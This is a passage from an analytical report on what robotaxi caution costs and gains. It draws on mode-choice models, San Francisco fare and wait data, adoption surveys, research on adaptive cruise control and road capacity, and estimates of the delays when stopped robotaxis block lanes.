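The crash record sets a rough limit on how much more caution could achieve. Three crashes with a serious injury or death in 271 million miles is about one per 100 million, though with so few crashes the true rate could be as high as three. Over 100 million miles, driving at 30 mph instead of 35 adds travel time worth about as much as preventing three-quarters of a death. To be worthwhile, the lower speed would have to prevent a large share of the serious harm in crashes involving Waymo's cars, including those in which another driver hits a stopped robotaxi.

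## What riders choose when robotaxis cost more and take longer

A more cautious robotaxi takes longer on each trip and completes fewer paid trips a day, so its operator may also have to charge more. Some riders accept this, but others order an Uber, drive themselves or stay at home. Estimating the cost of losing those riders requires a forecast of how many will leave, which transport researchers make with mode-choice models. San Francisco is hard to model because many people there pay more for a Waymo even though it takes longer to arrive.

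### From fares and minutes to market shares

A mode-choice model gives each way of making a trip a utility score, a number that rises as the option becomes more attractive. In the simplest models the score falls in proportion to generalized cost. The logit formula, which the economist Daniel McFadden set out in a 1974 paper, converts the scores into the share of travellers who pick each option:

share of option *i* = exp(aᵢ − θGᵢ) ÷ Σ exp(aⱼ − θGⱼ)

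*G* is an option's generalized cost, and *θ* measures how strongly travellers react to each extra dollar of it. The constant *a* covers everything besides fare and travel time, such as privacy or a dislike of buses. The denominator adds up the same expression for every option. The formula splits travellers among the options, rather than assigning them all to the best one, because people differ in ways the analyst can't observe. *Strategic Dispatching Equilibrium under Competition in Multi-Regional Ride-Hailing Markets* (2026) uses it to divide customers between rival ride-hailing companies and public transport.

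Cai and Wang (2026), in *From Trial to Deployment*, gave people in Wuhan, China, the details of a real 4.7-kilometre trip in the evening rush hour. The table combines the study's fares and times with illustrative values of 0.5 yuan a minute for time and 0.2 for *θ*, and sets every *a* to zero.

| Option | Cost (yuan) | Total minutes | Generalized cost (yuan) | Predicted share | Share if the robotaxi takes 6 minutes longer |
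|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi | 10.42 | 19 | 19.92 | 30% | 19% |
| Taxi or ride-hailing | 12.00 | 18 | 21.00 | 24% | 28% |
| Public transport | 2.00 | 34 | 19.00 | 36% | 41% |
| Private car | 19.74 | 11 | 25.24 | 10% | 12% |

The extra six minutes raise the robotaxi's generalized cost by 3 yuan, and it loses more than a third of its riders.

The same formula gives the average loss of consumer surplus, which is the fall in the natural logarithm of its denominator, divided by *θ*. Here the loss is 0.72 yuan, averaged over everyone making the trip, including those who would have taken the bus anyway. Counting a loss of 3 yuan for each rider who stays and half that for each rider who leaves gives an average of 0.73 yuan, so the halving shortcut works well for a delay of this size.

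The shortcut fails for a service pause, but a logit model can still estimate the loss to travellers. *Advancing Dynamic Ride-Pooling Simulation* (2026), which simulates people choosing between walking, driving, public transport and a shared ride, assigns an unavailable option a score of minus infinity and therefore a share of zero. Treating the Wuhan robotaxi this way gives a loss of 1.77 yuan per traveller, or about 6 yuan for each person who would have ridden in it. This estimate depends on the formula's assumption about how much the keenest riders would pay, which nobody has observed.

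Plain logit models are also poor at predicting what people switch to. When the robotaxi gets slower, the other options gain riders in proportion to the shares they already have, so half the people who leave it in the example end up on public transport. Someone who wanted a car to the door would more likely order another car. Researchers can correct for this by grouping similar options, and the correction matters here because buses and cars have different crash risks. The ride-pooling simulation also leaves out anything that happens after the traveller has chosen, such as an unplanned detour. A robotaxi model with the same omission would treat a rider who had been stranded for 40 minutes as no less likely than anyone else to book again.

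### Why survey answers and real choices differ

Analysts estimate *θ* and the constants from surveys or from real bookings, and the two can give different results. People surveyed in Wuhan saw four options side by side with exact fares and times, but few real customers compare options that carefully. *Leaving Money on the Dashboard*, by Fossett, Luca and Xu, compared prices for identical trips on Uber and Lyft and found that only 16.1 percent of people who opened one app also opened the other. The two prices differed by an average of $3.50 on rides that averaged $24.61, according to NBER's *Do Rideshare Users Comparison Shop?* (2026). Fossett and colleagues estimate that the trouble of comparing prices adds more than $300 million a year to the two companies' bookings in New York City.

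Some people who pay extra for a Waymo probably don't know they are doing so, which weakens the assumption behind revealed preference that customers know the prices they are choosing between. A customer who pays $3 more without checking the other app looks indifferent to the $3, but may never have known about it.

Survey answers have the opposite problem, since respondents know the prices but pay nothing. Respondents can also misunderstand the question. In a survey of about 2,000 people in California, Nevada, Arizona and Texas, more than half of those who had ridden in an autonomous vehicle said they had been in a Tesla robotaxi, TechCrunch reported in January 2026. Tesla then had roughly 160 ride-hailing cars in the Bay Area, all with an employee at the wheel, and had just removed the safety monitors from a few cars in Austin. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in San Francisco alone. Many of those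 respondents had probably ridden in a friend's Tesla with its driver-assistance software on.

### Fares and waits in San Francisco

That survey came from Obi, whose free app compares the prices and pickup times of ride-hailing services. Obi also sent simulated ride requests to the services in the San Francisco area and recorded their quotes, first in April 2025 and then between 27 November 2025 and 1 January 2026. The second round had more than 94,000 requests.

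| Service | Average fare, April 2025 | Average fare, late 2025 | Median fare, late 2025 | Average wait, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | $20.43 | $19.69 | $17.25 | 5.74 minutes |
| Uber | $15.58 | $17.47 | $14.94 | 3.15 minutes |
| Lyft | $14.44 | $15.47 | $12.99 | 5.14 minutes |
| Tesla, with a human driver | not yet in service | $8.17 | $7.39 | 15.32 minutes |

In April a Waymo ride cost 31 percent more than an Uber and 41 percent more than a Lyft. By the end of the year the premiums had fallen to 12.7 and 27.3 percent. Valuing waiting time at $26 an hour, the extra 2.6-minute wait compared with Uber adds $1.12, so an average Waymo customer gave up $3.34 in fare and waiting time combined, or $4.48 compared with Lyft. These totals exclude any extra time on the road.

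These quoted fares leave out tips. A robotaxi has no driver to tip, so a customer who usually tips Uber drivers 13 percent would have paid about the same for either car.

Obi's chief executive, Ashwini Anburajan, told TechCrunch that the "novelty is wearing off" in the Bay Area and that Waymo would have to price more competitively. The fares only partly support this, because $1.89 of the $2.63 drop in the gap between Waymo and Uber came from Uber raising its fares. The second round ran from Thanksgiving to New Year's Day, when holiday demand may have pushed up fares for human-driven rides more than in April.

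Waymo's average wait rose from 4.28 minutes to 5.74 over the same months. *Tesla's Robotaxi is way cheaper than Uber, Lyft, or Waymo* (Molla, 2026) reports that Waymo's waits outside peak hours fell, which implies that its waits at busy times grew considerably. heise's *Waymo robotaxis are more expensive and arrive later than the competition* had already described especially long afternoon and evening waits in the spring. Fare records leave out people who give up during those waits, so Waymo's market share reflects how many cars it has as well as how many people want one.

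Obi's prices warrant some caution because its business depends on people finding price comparisons worthwhile, and it announced the results in press releases. Its averages probably overstate what people paid, since they include surge prices that customers might have refused. The median fares reduce that problem and show a similar ranking, with slightly larger premiums of 15 percent over Uber and 33 percent over Lyft.

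Tesla's service was $11.52 cheaper than Waymo but took 9.6 minutes longer to arrive, a delay worth about $4.15. By that estimate, most people should have preferred Tesla by about $7 a ride, though its 156 cars could not serve that many riders.

Removing the driver does not necessarily lead to high fares. Maryland Smith (2026), the University of Maryland's business school, describes a model in which a robotaxi company enters a city with low fares and Uber and Lyft match them. So many people then switch from other ways of travelling that congestion grows and customers wait longer. In San Francisco, by contrast, Waymo entered at a premium, and its rivals' fares have risen so far. Rides with Zoox, which Amazon owns, could also cost more than an Uber, according to Carscoops' *Zoox Robotaxi Skips The Human Driver* (2026).

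### What the premium buys, and who pays it

Estimates of Waymo's share of the San Francisco ride-hailing market depend on what analysts count. Waymo took just over 14 percent of the city's ride-hailing card spending in the first two weeks of January 2025, up from about 1 percent two years after its launch there, according to Earnest Analytics' *Waymo is officially taking share from Uber in 2025* (2025). YipitData put its share at 27 percent by June 2025, ahead of Lyft, according to The Star's *Waymo leads autonomous taxi race in the US* (2025). Much of the difference arises because YipitData counts only rides that start and end inside Waymo's service area, which excluded airport trips, according to Donnelly's *Waymo and Lyft now have the same market share in San Francisco* (2025).

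Those shares allow a rough estimate of how much more riders will pay for a Waymo. In a logit model, two options with the same share have the same score. By the end of 2024, Waymo and Lyft each had about 22 percent of the rides inside Waymo's area. A few months later, Waymo's average fare was $5.99 higher than Lyft's, so its other qualities must have been worth about $6 a ride to people undecided between the two, plus enough to make up for any extra time. This assumes that riders compare the services, and if many of them never opened the Lyft app, the true figure is lower.

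Part of the $6 is for things other than automation, which Donnelly suggests are privacy and a cleaner, nicer car. People increasingly pay for similar things when a human is driving. *Inside the Q2 2026 Rideshare Economy* (2026), by Gridwise, a company that collects data from drivers, found that the premium share of Uber trips rose from 14 percent to about 20 percent in two years. A rider who would otherwise have ordered an Uber Black saves money by taking a Waymo, which a comparison with the cheapest Uber misses.

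There is some evidence that Waymo's appeal outlasts its novelty. More than a third of its customers came back 13 quarters after their first ride, a higher rate than Uber's or Lyft's, according to Earnest Analytics' *Waymo retention leads Uber, Lyft as it expands coverage area*. But customers with that much history must have been among Waymo's earliest, probably in Phoenix, and people who rode in driverless cars that early were enthusiasts.

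Some people are drawn to robotaxis by safety, while others stay away because they worry about it. In Obi's spring 2025 survey, announced that June, 70 percent of people who had used Waymo preferred it to Uber or Lyft, and 42.7 percent of all respondents would pay a premium of up to $10. Obi's later survey found that safety was the most common worry about robotaxis. Women trusted them less than men did, with 47 percent of women and 57 percent of men willing to let one pick up a child (Obi 2026).

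In June 2026, Waymo began selling shorter waits through an invitation-only membership that gives frequent riders priority when it assigns cars and returns 10 percent of their fares as credit (Waymo, 2026). The membership costs $29.99 a month (Popa, 2026). A member who spends $300 a month, or about 15 average rides, gets the whole fee back in credit, so the shorter wait is free. Waymo could learn more about what riders will pay to wait less from members who ride only five or six times a month, because their credit covers less of the fee.

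YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) uses receipts to compare two groups of regular Uber customers in Los Angeles, the Bay Area and Phoenix: 268 who first used Waymo's own app in the second half of 2025, and 9,493 who never rode in a Waymo. In the first half of 2025, the future Waymo riders took 18.6 Uber trips each, 72 percent more than the others. A year later, Uber trips had fallen by 13.8 percent among Waymo riders and 13.2 percent among the others. But Waymo riders' total trips on Uber, Lyft and Waymo rose from 22.8 to 25.3 in six months, while the others' total fell from 12.9 to 11.4.

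If the Waymo riders had followed the others' trend, they would have taken about 20 trips each, so roughly five trips per rider appear to be additional. Some of these probably replaced a drive in the rider's own car, a bus ride or a walk, and some may not have been made otherwise. YipitData warns that these are associations. People choose when to try Waymo, and someone who has just sold a car has a good reason to sign up.

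Heavy ride-hailing users may also mind the wait less, as the most frequent customers in the Lyft experiments seemed to. If Waymo's riders are like them, an estimate based on all travellers overstates the burden a more cautious car places on the average rider.

Ride-hail drivers in Los Angeles have been working and earning less overall since Waymo arrived, according to Gridwise data reported in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026). If Waymo had caused most of that decline, its riders' Uber trips should have fallen faster than other people's, but in the receipts they didn't. The receipts cover 268 riders, so they could miss a modest effect.

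Robotaxi trips in California rose by an average of 15 percent a month from August 2023, according to a study described in Streetsblog's *Why, Robot*. At that rate, they doubled about every five months. Growth had slowed by September 2025, when Waymo gave a million paid rides in the state. That was 182 percent more than a year earlier, or about 9 percent growth a month. Donnelly compares that million with 25 to 27 million Uber and Lyft trips a month, which puts Waymo at around 4 percent of the state's market. Waymo was adding cars and neighbourhoods throughout, so the growth shows that people took the rides it offered, but not how many more would have ridden if the cars had been faster or cheaper.

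### What a first ride does

The best evidence on how riding in a robotaxi changes later choices comes from China. *Beyond Automation*, by Shen, Liang and colleagues, studies a large ride-hailing platform that added robotaxis in one district of a major city in May 2022, without announcing it beforehand. A robotaxi cost about the same as an ordinary car. Customers could tick a box for a robotaxi, a human driver or both. If they ticked both, the platform sent whichever car suited its dispatching best, regardless of who they were.

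This is close to random assignment. The study covered 15,220 customers who had ticked both boxes, from four months before the launch to four months after. Of these, 5,813 got at least one robotaxi ride and 9,407 never did. Before the launch, the two groups' ride numbers had moved in parallel. Afterwards, the robotaxi riders took 0.175 more rides a week than predicted from the comparison group, an increase of 23.2 percent. They also took 10.2 percent more rides on requests for human drivers alone.

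The lottery was not perfect, because people who travel more get more chances at a robotaxi. Someone whose travel happened to increase after the launch was therefore more likely to end up among the riders. To check this, the researchers matched 4,433 riders with similar customers who had asked for a robotaxi in the same week and got a human driver. They found a larger effect, 0.25 rides a week. The increase in human-driven rides is less certain. When the researchers compared the riders with matched customers who had never asked for a robotaxi, it shrank from 0.071 rides a week to 0.017, too small to distinguish from zero. The study therefore doesn't establish that robotaxis bring human drivers more work.

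Some of the new rides came from competing companies. Many Chinese customers order through Gaode, a map app that sends one request to several platforms at once. After riding in a robotaxi, customers who used both Gaode and the platform's own app took about 0.26 more rides a week inside the robotaxi district and 0.14 fewer outside it. Customers who appeared to use only the platform's app took 0.16 more inside the district, with no change elsewhere. These customers also rode on more days and from more places, so at least part of their increase was new ride-hailing travel.

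The drop outside the district is a further cost of limited coverage. Shen and colleagues compare the missing robotaxi to an attractive product that a shop advertises but does not have in stock. Customers who could not get a robotaxi took some of their business to other platforms. A company that offers robotaxis in half a city could therefore lose rides in the other half, where its human-driven service has not changed.

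Because the robotaxi cost the same as an ordinary car, this study cannot show how many riders would have paid more. Cai and Wang's survey in Wuhan gives a partial answer. Baidu, the Chinese search company, runs its Apollo robotaxis there and attracted riders with fares of about a third of the taxi rate. The researchers surveyed people on the street near robotaxi stops in October 2024 and online in March 2025, and kept 336 responses. About 60 percent of respondents had ridden in a robotaxi. Each ranked robotaxi, taxi, public transport and private car for ten trips of 4 to 18 kilometres, with fares and travel times taken from the companies' apps and Baidu's maps.

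Half the respondents put the robotaxi first for at least five of the ten trips. About 66 percent agreed that it was safe, and 59 percent planned to use it regularly. But only 36 percent said they would keep riding often if the fare matched or slightly exceeded a taxi's, and 34 percent said they would not. Many people in Wuhan, then, like robotaxis mainly at a discount, while San Francisco riders pay a premium. The San Francisco evidence is stronger because those riders spent their own money, but they are a small minority of travellers in a rich city. The Wuhan sample probably leans towards fans too, since the researchers recruited people at the stops.

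Cai and Wang also fitted a statistical model of what drives adoption, but its results do not support their conclusion that cost sensitivity and intention to ride mattered most. The t-values, which measure how far an estimate stands out from chance, were 0.44 and 0.42, and researchers normally look for about 2. Their measure of cost sensitivity is also based mostly on agreement with the question about riding at taxi prices, so a high score means that a person cares less about cost.

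### How safe people say a car must be

Caution might also be what persuades people to ride. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked 4,566 people in three studies how safe a self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in it. In one study, 1,745 Americans from a nationally representative sample said what percentage of the average human driver's accidents an Uber or Lyft would have to avoid, with half answering for a self-driving car and half for a human driver. Only 11 percent of those asked about self-driving cars would accept one that was 10 percent safer than the average human driver.

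Overconfidence explains part of this. The typical respondent believed that 66 percent of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and the better people thought they drove, the safer they required the car to be. A second study of 896 people, which used a scale based on ranking, gave similar results, with the median respondent claiming to drive more safely than 76 percent of Americans.

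Distrust of machines explains the rest. In the third study, 1,925 people on average required a human driver to be safer than 68 percent of drivers, and a self-driving car to be safer than 79 percent. The researchers told half of them beforehand that most people overrate their own driving. Those people lowered their ratings of their own driving by about 12 points and required less of human drivers, but their requirements for self-driving cars barely changed.

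These answers are the best argument that adoption depends on caution. If 11 percent of travel moved to cars that were 10 percent safer, crashes would fall by only about 1 percent. If companies waited until the cars were 80 percent safer and 40 percent of travel moved to them, crashes would fall by 32 percent. An early launch can also do lasting damage. Shariff and colleagues cite attacks on self-driving cars after an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and research on betrayal. In one experiment, people awarded larger damages for a fire caused by a smoke alarm than for one caused by a refrigerator, because the alarm was supposed to protect them. A company that advertises safety can expect the same reaction to its crashes.

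People do not live by these answers even with human drivers. Someone who insists on a driver safer than 68 percent of others should turn down about two Ubers in three, yet passengers get into them every day knowing nothing about the driver's record. The difference between 68 and 79 is probably a better guide than the 79 to how much more people want from a machine. Shariff and colleagues acknowledge that real behaviour could differ substantially from their results, and mention stories of passengers who start out nervous, quickly become comfortable, and then trust the car too much.

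Later evidence mostly fits those stories. The Chinese customers asked for robotaxis within four months of an unannounced launch, long before the service could have proved its safety on the road, and those who got one rode more afterwards. In Obi's spring 2025 survey, people who had ridden in a Waymo named safety, technical failure and hacking as concerns 8 to 15 percent less often than people who hadn't. Across Obi's two surveys, the share comfortable with autonomous vehicles rose from 35 to 63 percent in less than a year. That is suspiciously fast, and the surveys covered different states, so part of the increase may reflect differences in who answered.

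This evidence doesn't show that people would ride in self-driving cars much less safe than Waymo's. Waymo's injury crash rate is about 82 percent below that of human drivers, which meets the safety demands of many people in the first study. Its riders may be comfortable because the cars are that safe, and a service only 10 percent safer than the average human driver, with a crash in the news every month, might lose them. Surveys of riders also leave out people who have never booked a ride, who have the strictest demands.

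The demands in these studies concern crash records, though, not driving style. They give a company a reason to test longer before launch and to publish its results, but they do not show that nervous people would prefer a car that drives at 25 mph in a 35 mph zone. Passengers can't feel the crash rate fall from 0.7 to 0.6 injuries per million miles, but they do notice an extra ten minutes. In Obi's later survey, 45 percent of respondents called price a major problem with ride-hailing and 34 percent named waiting. For people who already ride, more caution on the road makes both problems worse, so it has to be justified by the crashes it prevents.

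## What cautious cars cost other road users

Riders can choose whether to accept a slow robotaxi trip. The drivers behind them also lose time, but they have no say and receive none of the fare. Suppose a robotaxi travels at 30 mph on a single-lane road with a 35 mph limit, holding up three cars that would otherwise drive at the limit. Everyone loses about 17 seconds a mile. At the federal value of travel time, $21.80 an hour, the delay costs the rider about 10 cents a mile. *Regulating Robotaxis*, a 2026 law review article, cites an American average of 1.5 people per car. At that occupancy, the delay costs the people in the three cars a total of about 47 cents a mile.

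A company that sets its cars' speed by watching its own bookings will respond to the 10-cent cost to its riders and ignore the 47-cent cost to the drivers behind, because those drivers weren't going to book the ride. Some of the benefits of caution are external too, since a slower car is less dangerous to pedestrians, who pay nothing for the protection. An analyst has to count both the external costs and the external benefits.

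### Following distance and road capacity

The most vehicles that one lane can carry past a point depends on how closely they follow each other:

vehicles per hour = 3,600 ÷ seconds between cars

If cars pass a point 1.5 seconds apart, measured from the front of one car to the front of the next, a lane carries 2,400 an hour. At 2.5 seconds apart, it carries 1,440, which is 40 percent fewer.

Drivers and engineers often measure the gap from bumper to bumper, which leaves out the car's own length and the space it would keep when stopped. If those come to 7.5 metres, they add 0.56 seconds per car at 30 mph. Raising the bumper-to-bumper gap from 1.5 to 2.5 seconds then cuts the maximum flow from about 1,750 to 1,180 cars an hour, or by about a third.

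By the same arithmetic, the braking assumption in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety affects how many cars a lane can carry. In the earlier example at 30 mph, the required gap was 18, 22 or 33 metres, depending on how hard the car in front was assumed to brake. With cars 5 metres long, a lane can carry about 2,100, 1,800 or 1,270 cars an hour at those gaps.

A longer gap delays nobody on a clear road, but it delays the cars behind it in a queue. Suppose a bottleneck runs at its limit of 2,400 cars an hour for a full hour, and 1 percent of the cars are robotaxis that each leave an extra second of space in front. The last car gets through 24 seconds late, which its driver won't notice. If half the cars are robotaxis, the last car is 20 minutes late.

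The cost per robotaxi can be high even when there are few of them. One that passes at the start of that hour delays about 2,400 cars by a second each, which adds up to 40 minutes of car time, or an hour of people's time, worth $21.80. That is more than the average Waymo fare in San Francisco. A robotaxi near the end of the hour delays almost nobody. At a traffic light where ten waiting cars all get through on the next green, the extra second costs about 9 cents. These are upper estimates, because other drivers move into long gaps and use some of the space.

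Lyu, Guo and Roncoli (2026), in *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic*, fitted the same car-following model to large sets of recorded trips by automated and human-driven cars. The automated cars left longer gaps than people did at 10 metres per second (about 22 mph), but shorter ones at about 45 and 67 mph. In the resulting calculations, automated cars lowered traffic flow at city speeds and raised it at freeway speeds. Low-speed flow was worst in mixed traffic, because automated cars kept especially long gaps behind human drivers.

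Some of the difference may come from the roads rather than the drivers, since Lyu and colleagues found that the fitted values for human drivers varied with recording location. The study also leaves out lane changes. Still, the pattern suggests that a robotaxi company that keeps its cars off freeways concentrates them on the streets where their caution takes up the most road space.

### What tests of adaptive cruise control found

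Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds a car at a set speed and slows it when it nears a vehicle ahead. Millions of people own cars with it. The driver can choose a short or long following gap, so researchers can test the same car at a bold setting and a cautious one.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental Diagrams of Commercial Adaptive Cruise Control*, combined measurements from 17 car models made by eight manufacturers. They used the distances the cars kept at steady speeds to calculate how many cars an hour a lane could carry at 65 mph. At the closest following setting, the model with the highest capacity would allow 3,593. At the widest setting, three models would allow 1,323 to 1,387. Their comparisons imply roughly 2,060 for an average human driver, so the most cautious settings would reduce capacity by about a third.

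Traffic rarely holds a steady speed. When a car slows slightly, the driver behind takes a moment to respond, gets too close and has to brake a little harder. If every driver does this, a small dip in speed grows into a stop further back. Engineers call a line of cars string stable if such dips shrink as they pass backwards, and string unstable if they grow.

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues drove seven 2018 models from two makes for more than 1,200 miles to test their adaptive cruise control (ACC). In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (2019), they concluded that all seven were string unstable at both the shortest and longest following-distance settings. They then ran seven identical cars in a line behind a leader travelling at 50 mph, with ACC on its shortest setting. When the leader slowed by 6 mph, the last car slowed by 25 mph and fell below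 the minimum speed for its ACC, which handed control back to the driver.

In simulations with models fitted to these cars, the dip in speed grew more slowly at the longest gap setting for most of them, because a long gap gives a car time to respond gently. Caution therefore reduces the number of cars that fit on the road, but it can also smooth out the waves that cause jams for no visible reason. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025) describes a 2018 experiment in which 21 cars drove around a circular track. Stop-and-go waves formed while people drove, and traffic became noticeably smoother when one car switched to automatic control with a long gap.

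That result would make a cautious robotaxi a public benefit, but cars on the market have not reproduced it. In one simple model that Korbmacher and colleagues analyse, traffic stays stable only if the time gap is at least twice the time a car takes to adjust its speed. Five ACC cars tested on a Swedish track took 1.7 to 2.5 seconds to respond, while the widest gaps in the cars Gunter and colleagues tested were about 2 seconds. ACC is slow to respond because manufacturers have tuned it for comfort. Lapardhaja, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Commercial adaptive cruise control (ACC) and capacity drop at freeway bottlenecks*, also blame its limited detection range.

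In the trajectories that Lyu and colleagues studied, automated cars were more likely than human drivers to amplify slow disturbances under most conditions, and the effect was strongest when many automated cars drove in a row. A robotaxi's better sensors might reduce the problem, but these trajectories do not show that they do. In simulated lines of 100 vehicles, the worst mixtures could multiply a disturbance about 3.5 times at 22 mph, while at 67 mph there was almost no amplification.

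Forecasts of how adaptive cruise control (ACC) will affect traffic disagree widely. *ACC, queue storage, and worrisome news for cities* (Lapardhaja, Doig Godier and colleagues, 2024) cites one model, by Shang and Stern, in which capacity falls by 35 percent once every car uses ACC, and others in which it rises, in some cases by 35 percent or more. The paper argues that this debate misses a larger problem for cities, the space that queues take up. Cars using ACC leave bigger gaps than human drivers do when traffic is crawling or stopped. A 100-metre block holds 14 cars if each takes up 7 metres, but only nine if each takes up 11. Once a queue reaches back through a junction, it also blocks people who are going somewhere else.

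The team measured this with test cars on real roads, including when the cars came to a full stop, and used the results to simulate two simplified cities. With adaptive cruise control (ACC) in wide use, total rush-hour travel time rose by up to 12 percent in a city modelled on downtown Los Angeles, and by up to 87 percent in one modelled on midtown Manhattan, where blocks are short and streets are already full. These forecasts assume that drivers leave ACC on in heavy traffic, which several carmakers advise against. The problem largely disappeared when the researchers programmed the cars to stop closer together. Robotaxis could do the same with little loss of safety, since a long gap in front of a stationary car prevents few crashes.

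### Stopped robotaxis

A car that stops in the road when its software is unsure protects its rider and blocks the lane. The delay behind it grows with the square of the time it stands there, because a longer stop holds up more people and holds each of them up for longer:

total delay = ½ × T² × (q × s) ÷ (s − q)

Here *T* is how long the lane stays blocked, *q* is how many cars arrive per hour, and *s* is how many can leave per hour once it clears. Suppose 600 cars an hour arrive on a street with no room to pass, and 1,800 an hour can leave. With time valued at $21.80 an hour, a half-minute stop costs the people behind about $1 and the robotaxi's own passenger 18 cents, or 36 cents at the doubled rate for unexpected stops. A two-minute stop costs the people behind $16, and a ten-minute stop $409. The formula overstates the cost of much longer blockages, because drivers turn round or take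 another street.

The worst cases involve many cars at once. Cars in a fleet run the same software, so whatever confuses one is likely to confuse others nearby, whereas human drivers make mistakes at different times and places. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo's cars blocked junctions until the company suspended service. Waymo explained afterwards that its cars treat a dead signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm. This check takes seconds on an ordinary day, but so many cars asked at once that replies came late, causing long delays.

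Similar jams have followed. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars became stranded in heavy traffic in the Presidio, a San Francisco park, and some ran out of power and needed towing (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). Nobody reported injuries. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, raised the matter with the state (Barmann, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, 2026). In the November storm, Waymo suspended service only after several robotaxis had stopped at flooded streets and caused jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). An early pause, like the one five days later, deprives riders of their trips but keeps the cars from blocking everyone else, so its total cost can be lower even though more riders lose out.

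Blocked emergency vehicles need a separate calculation because the delay can lower a patient's chance of surviving. If a minute's delay raises a patient's risk of death by one percentage point, it costs $142,000 at the federal value of a statistical life, as much as about 350 of the ten-minute jams above. San Francisco's first responders say robotaxis have blocked emergency routes and slowed their response, and a city supervisor wants to fine the companies when this happens (ABC7 San Francisco, *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response*, 2026). *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found the same kind of disruption, as well as close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

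A fine would make the company pay for delays that other road users now bear. It could rise with the square of the stop's length, as the delay does, so that short stops incur small charges and long ones steep charges. But if a city charges for blocked lanes and not for crash harm, it would reward companies whose cars keep going when they should stop, so the two charges need to be in proportion to each other.

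### Are cautious cars hit from behind more often?

Waymo's cars have had 88 rear-end injury crashes, while human drivers would have had 169 over the same distance. Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's total only because its cars have so few crashes of other kinds, so the high share doesn't show that other drivers keep running into cars that brake too readily.

Which car hit the other matters more. Human drivers are hit from behind as often as they hit someone else, so they would have been struck in about 85 of the 169 crashes. If the eight-to-one ratio that Jang found for driverless cars holds for Waymo, its cars were struck in about 78 of the 88 crashes and hit someone else in about 10. Waymo's cars would then run into the car in front far less often than human drivers do, but be struck from behind about as often.

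Even this comparison slightly understates how often robotaxis are struck. The people hurt in a rear-end crash are often in the car that was struck, and about half the driverless cars in Jang's data had no passengers. Suppose 60 percent of these crashes injure only people in the struck car. A fleet with half its cars empty would then record 30 percent fewer injury crashes for the same number of collisions, so the 78 would be equivalent to about 111 if every car were occupied. On that assumption, robotaxis are struck about 30 percent more often than human-driven cars.

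A long gap ahead lets an automated car brake gently, which helps the driver behind. But several studies have found that people follow automated cars more closely than they follow human-driven cars, which may cancel out the safety benefit of the longer gap.

The cost is small in any case. The extra 26 or so injury crashes in 271 million miles are about one per 10 million miles. Federal guidance values a minor injury at 0.3 percent of the value of a statistical life, or about $43,000, so the extra crashes would cost less than half a cent a mile if the injuries were minor. If the injuries were ten times as costly, the crashes would cost about 4 cents a mile.

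### The car that always yields

Millard-Ball's argument about drivers who exploit a polite car applies with more force to pedestrians. Someone waiting to cross in front of moving traffic gains by stepping out if:

value of the wait avoided > chance that the car fails to stop × harm if it hits

Saving a pedestrian ten seconds is worth about 6 cents at the federal rate for valuing time. If being hit does $1 million of harm on average, stepping out in front of a car is worthwhile only when the chance that it fails to stop is below 6 in 100 million. Pedestrians don't calculate this, but they act as if a driver might be drunk or looking at a phone, and they wait. If a car is certain to stop, the risk is zero and the pedestrian's best choice is always to go. A robotaxi on a busy shopping street might therefore hardly move.

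When a robotaxi waits for a pedestrian to cross, the pedestrian's gain offsets part of the loss to the rider and the drivers queued behind. The law already gives pedestrians priority at marked crosswalks, so an analyst shouldn't count waits there as a cost of excess caution.

Waymo's more assertive style may make other drivers hesitate again, but it works less well on pedestrians, because nobody believes the company would let its car hit one. People can also take advantage of a car that will not push past them. Barmann reports a vandalism incident that left a Waymo passenger helpless and in serious danger.

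Most of the field evidence concerns drivers. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* uses 25,906 nine-second recordings released by Waymo to compare 706 cut-ins in front of a Waymo with 3,172 in front of a nearby human driver. The typical gap was 7.6 metres in front of the Waymo and 9.6 metres in front of the human driver. Among events at similar speeds, the difference was still about 1.7 metres.

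These drivers may be taking advantage of a car that will not react aggressively, or they may trust it to brake smoothly. The details favour the second explanation. Drivers left gaps of less than 5 metres in 9 percent of cut-ins in front of a Waymo, compared with 14 percent in front of a person. Nine times out of ten, the car pulling in was going at least as fast as the Waymo, so the gap was not shrinking. The Waymo typically slowed by only 2.4 km/h afterwards, compared with 1.4 km/h for a human driver. The smoothing in Waymo's recordings may hide abrupt changes of behaviour near intersections, according to *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025). That is less of a problem here, because the cut-in study used stretches of highway and main road where the Waymo was moving steadily.

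People do treat self-driving cars differently, but so far this adds a second or two of delay per cut-in. Pedestrians may change their habits only when robotaxis are common, because someone crossing two lanes can count on both lanes stopping only if the next car in each is a robotaxi. If 5 percent of cars are robotaxis, this happens once in 400 crossings. If 90 percent are, it happens about four times in five.

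### What can be priced per mile today

Several of these costs are large enough to price now, one robotaxi at a time. Others arise only when many robotaxis share a street.

| Effect | Illustrative cost to others now | As robotaxis multiply |
|---|---|---|
| Driving at 30 mph instead of 35 | 16 cents a mile for each car stuck behind | Grows in proportion |
| One extra second of gap | Nothing on a clear road, 9 cents at a light, up to $22 in an hour-long queue | Grows in proportion until queues block other junctions, then faster |
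| Blocking a lane | $1 for half a minute, $409 for ten minutes | Grows faster than the fleet if many cars stop together |
| Being hit from behind | Probably under half a cent a mile | Grows in proportion, or less if the cars behind are also robotaxis |
| Amplified stop-and-go waves | Too small to measure | Matters when many automated cars drive in a row |
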